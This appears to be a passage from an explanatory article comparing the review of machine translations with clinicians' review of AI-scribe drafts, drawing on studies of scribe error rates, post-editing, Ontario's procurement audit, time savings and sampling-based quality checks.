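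All three models made critical errors in two passages of that text. A reader who doesn't know ancient Greek couldn't safely have relied on any of them, and comparing the three translations would have helped only where their mistakes differed.

The stricter rule still catches only errors that fall within the sample. If the reversed clause is the only critical error in the contract, a random 1,000-word passage has about a 5% chance of including it. MQM is therefore better for comparing translators or systems than for checking one important document.

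Scorers also disagree. *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), a study of Korean, had two more annotators independently score 100 passages. Their scores correlated at 0.57 for fluency, 0.54 for accuracy and 0.34 for style, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The annotators were undergraduates, and professionals may agree more. But if a second scorer rated one of the minor errors in the contract as major, the score would fall to 97.8, below the pass mark. An agency could reduce such disputes by having two people score any text close to the pass mark.

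### What post-editors miss

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) counted what happened to each error when two groups edited machine translations of specialised texts. One group were translators and the other were experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language:

| | NLP experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine drafts | 353 | 358 |
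| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left unchanged | 68 | 131 |
| New errors introduced | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the edited texts | 131 | 190 |

The NLP experts corrected about the same share of errors as the reviewers find in the invented example, and the translators corrected considerably fewer.

Both groups also introduced errors, which the invented example assumes never happens. The NLP experts had added a quarter of the errors in their finished texts. When they changed something that was already right, they made it wrong about 25% of the time, and the translators did so about 35% of the time. An editor who rewrites correct sentences to suit her taste therefore spends time and risks adding errors. These counts don't distinguish errors by severity, so they don't show which group left the more serious ones.

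Agencies have tried to speed up editing by highlighting the words most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (2025) tested this with professional post-editors and found that highlights did not reliably make them faster. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the editors given highlights worked more slowly with them than they later did without them, and some took up to twice as long. Practice may explain part of that difference, because they edited the texts without highlights last. Poor highlights may also waste time by drawing editors' attention to correct words.

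Editing time varied greatly between translators and between passages. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation when it included the translator and the passage, and 41% when it didn't.

Translators often complain that agencies pay less per word for post-editing than for translation. Because of this variation, the lower rate can either raise or reduce their hourly pay. Suppose an agency pays half the usual rate. A translator earns more per hour if the draft is good enough to edit in a third of the time it would take to translate the text, but over a third less if editing takes 80% of that time. Payment per word also rewards her for approving sentences quickly. An hourly rate would remove that incentive and make the agency pay for the extra time a bad draft takes.

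Translators also complain that looking for mistakes in fluent text all day is tiring. That is plausible, and the fatigue would make errors easier to miss late in the day, but data on editing speed can't confirm or rule out that the work is tiring.

### What a clinician signs

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician reads, edits and signs the draft, and is then responsible for all of it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes mistakes that doctors at one heart clinic had to catch. The software transcribed the drug name "nebivolol" as the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". After another patient described a history of cancer, it added advice to continue chemotherapy.

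Those mistakes are easy to notice, but a plausible wrong dose is not. Unlike most reviewers of AI work, the clinician was in the room and may remember what the patient said. But unless she opens the transcript, she can only check the note against her memory.

### How often the drafts are wrong

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe on 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the unedited drafts from their own visits. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the drafts left out something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained something the AI had made up. In addition, 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it.

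If that share held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 had a serious error. The study doesn't show how many of those errors the physicians removed before signing. It may also undercount omissions, because the physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and wouldn't have noticed a missing detail if they had forgotten it by then.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer commercial scribes on 142 consultations, none with a real patient, which produced 565 draft notes. AI models proposed possible errors, and a panel of other AI reviewers rejected any they could justify rejecting. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the drafts. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a linked patient record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%. Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

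Many of the errors concerned medicines and allergies. Notes from two of the scribes also included physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it confirmed 79.0% of proposed errors, up from 9.3%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the drafts they rechecked had an error. A clinic therefore can't compare two vendors' error rates unless both used the same definition and method.

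Human-written notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that reported made-up content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a test for the US Veterans Health Administration, 30 raters compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. The AI notes scored lower, according to HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026).

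### Ontario's approved scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows that a public body can give accuracy little weight when choosing an AI scribe. The province's purchasing agency tested each bidder on two simulated consultations. All 20 approved vendors produced notes with errors, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in that stage of the evaluation and had no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved.

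Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), replied that the audit described scribes from 2024 and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". His point about the date is fair, but his point about review makes the system's safety depend on doctors checking the notes. OntarioMD, which the purchasing agency had consulted on the bidding process, had issued guidelines to doctors on checking notes, but Ontario did not require doctors to attest in the software that they had checked them.

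The Auditor General recommended requiring that attestation. It would remind doctors of their duty, but the Cigna timings showed that people can sign off on work much faster than they can read it.

### Do clinicians' edits remove the errors?

Clinicians make substantive corrections to AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medicines. One clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. But the comparison would not reveal errors that clinicians left unchanged, and it included only notes that clinicians had edited.

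Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) also used the transcripts in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study in a Melbourne emergency department. They found that doctors made 872 additions to 248 drafts, and about 83% of the additions contained information that was in the transcript but that the scribe had left out of the draft. This is good evidence that doctors repair omissions, though the study didn't count the omissions they missed.

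Two other sources come closer to measuring the errors that remain after review. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tested 50 AI drafts that did not come from recorded consultations. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted this detail, but the least experienced left it in. One invented detail is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

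*For the record*, a review of the field, reports a much larger effect in notes drafted with speech recognition, where human review cut the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result may not apply to AI scribes, because dictation software only transcribes what the clinician says, while a scribe also selects what to leave out. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying evidence from the older systems directly to the new ones.

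The amount of editing alone is a weak measure of how carefully physicians review drafts. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged, which could be reasonable, since they had found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that variation reflects specialty and taste, but a clinic could still start by checking a few notes from the physicians who change almost nothing.

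### Time saved and time for review

Scribes usually save only about a minute per patient. The largest study in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* covered 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions. Those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, or 40 seconds per patient if appointments last 20 minutes. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that scribes saved about 73 seconds per patient across 10,336 emergency visits.

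*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports that time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for 3,442 physicians who used a scribe. It also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for physicians without one, so the scribe accounted for perhaps 12 of the 30 seconds saved per note.

Larger estimates of time saved tend to come from simulations or models. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care, documentation time fell by 69%, but the whole visit was not significantly shorter. Akhlaghi and colleagues estimated a saving of 7.1 hours over 248 notes, or 1.7 minutes each. They did not time the doctors but assumed that a doctor reviews a draft at ordinary reading speed, which works out at 45 seconds per note and leaves no time to look anything up in the transcript. At least one author is affiliated with the company that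 supplied the scribe.

If an AI scribe saves an emergency doctor 73 seconds but she spends an extra 73 seconds checking the note, she saves no time. She may still prefer the scribe because it lets her look at the patient instead of the keyboard. But if her hospital books more patients because it expects the scribe to save time, as an expert quoted by TechTarget fears, she will have less time for the review that the hospital relies on.

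### Who else checks a signed note?

Few health systems have published a programme in which someone other than the signing clinician checks a random sample of signed AI-drafted notes. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, ran one of the biggest quality programmes for an AI scribe, a ten-week pilot in 2024 with 63,000 patient visits. Greene reports in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* that clinicians rated the drafts from 14% of visits, and 78% of those ratings were four or five stars. Staff also read more than 3,600 comments and passed problems on to the vendor.

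This was useful for improving the product, but the ratings came from the scribe's own users and were of drafts. An outside checker would also have had trouble finding a misheard word, because Kaiser doesn't keep the audio.

Ordinary peer review comes closer to an independent check. MIT Health reviewed about a dozen of each clinician's roughly 2,500 visits a year, according to Notable, a company that sells AI for peer review. The reviews weren't specific to AI notes. If 12 random notes contain no errors, the clinician's error rate could still be as high as 22%. But a clinic with 50 clinicians would review 600 notes, and if none contained an error, the upper limit for the clinic's error rate would be 0.5%. Reviewing a dozen notes per clinician can therefore help a clinic assess the scribe, even though it's too few to judge any one doctor's notes reliably.

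*Beyond Time Saved* proposes that clinicians write their own brief version of one note in 20 before they open the AI's, which is one note a day for a clinician who sees 20 patients. Comparing the two versions should expose omissions that she would overlook while reading the AI's draft, though she would still be checking her own work.

A reviewer can check a translation against the original text, but can later check a clinical note against the consultation only if the clinic keeps a recording or transcript. Keeping one creates a privacy risk, so a clinic might keep transcripts only for a random sample of consenting patients and delete them after the check.

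Translators also have a shared scoring system, although raters disagree when using it. Clinics often use a note-quality scale called PDQI-9, but Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency notes in which two raters' scores correlated at only 0.07. The Davis physicians used a simpler score that accounts for severity, but it has the same weakness that MQM would have without its rule on critical errors. A note with one error of the worst severity still gets 3 out of 4. Nineteen of the Davis drafts contained a serious error, but only 11 scored below 3.

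A hospital could adopt the translators' stricter rule and fail any sampled note with a wrong dose or an invented examination. It would also need to find out which other records picked up the error after the note was signed. Sorin and Klang point out in *AI Scribe Safety* (2026) that a later medication list may repeat a wrong dose, and other clinicians may copy it into referrals. Correcting the original note would then leave the copies wrong.
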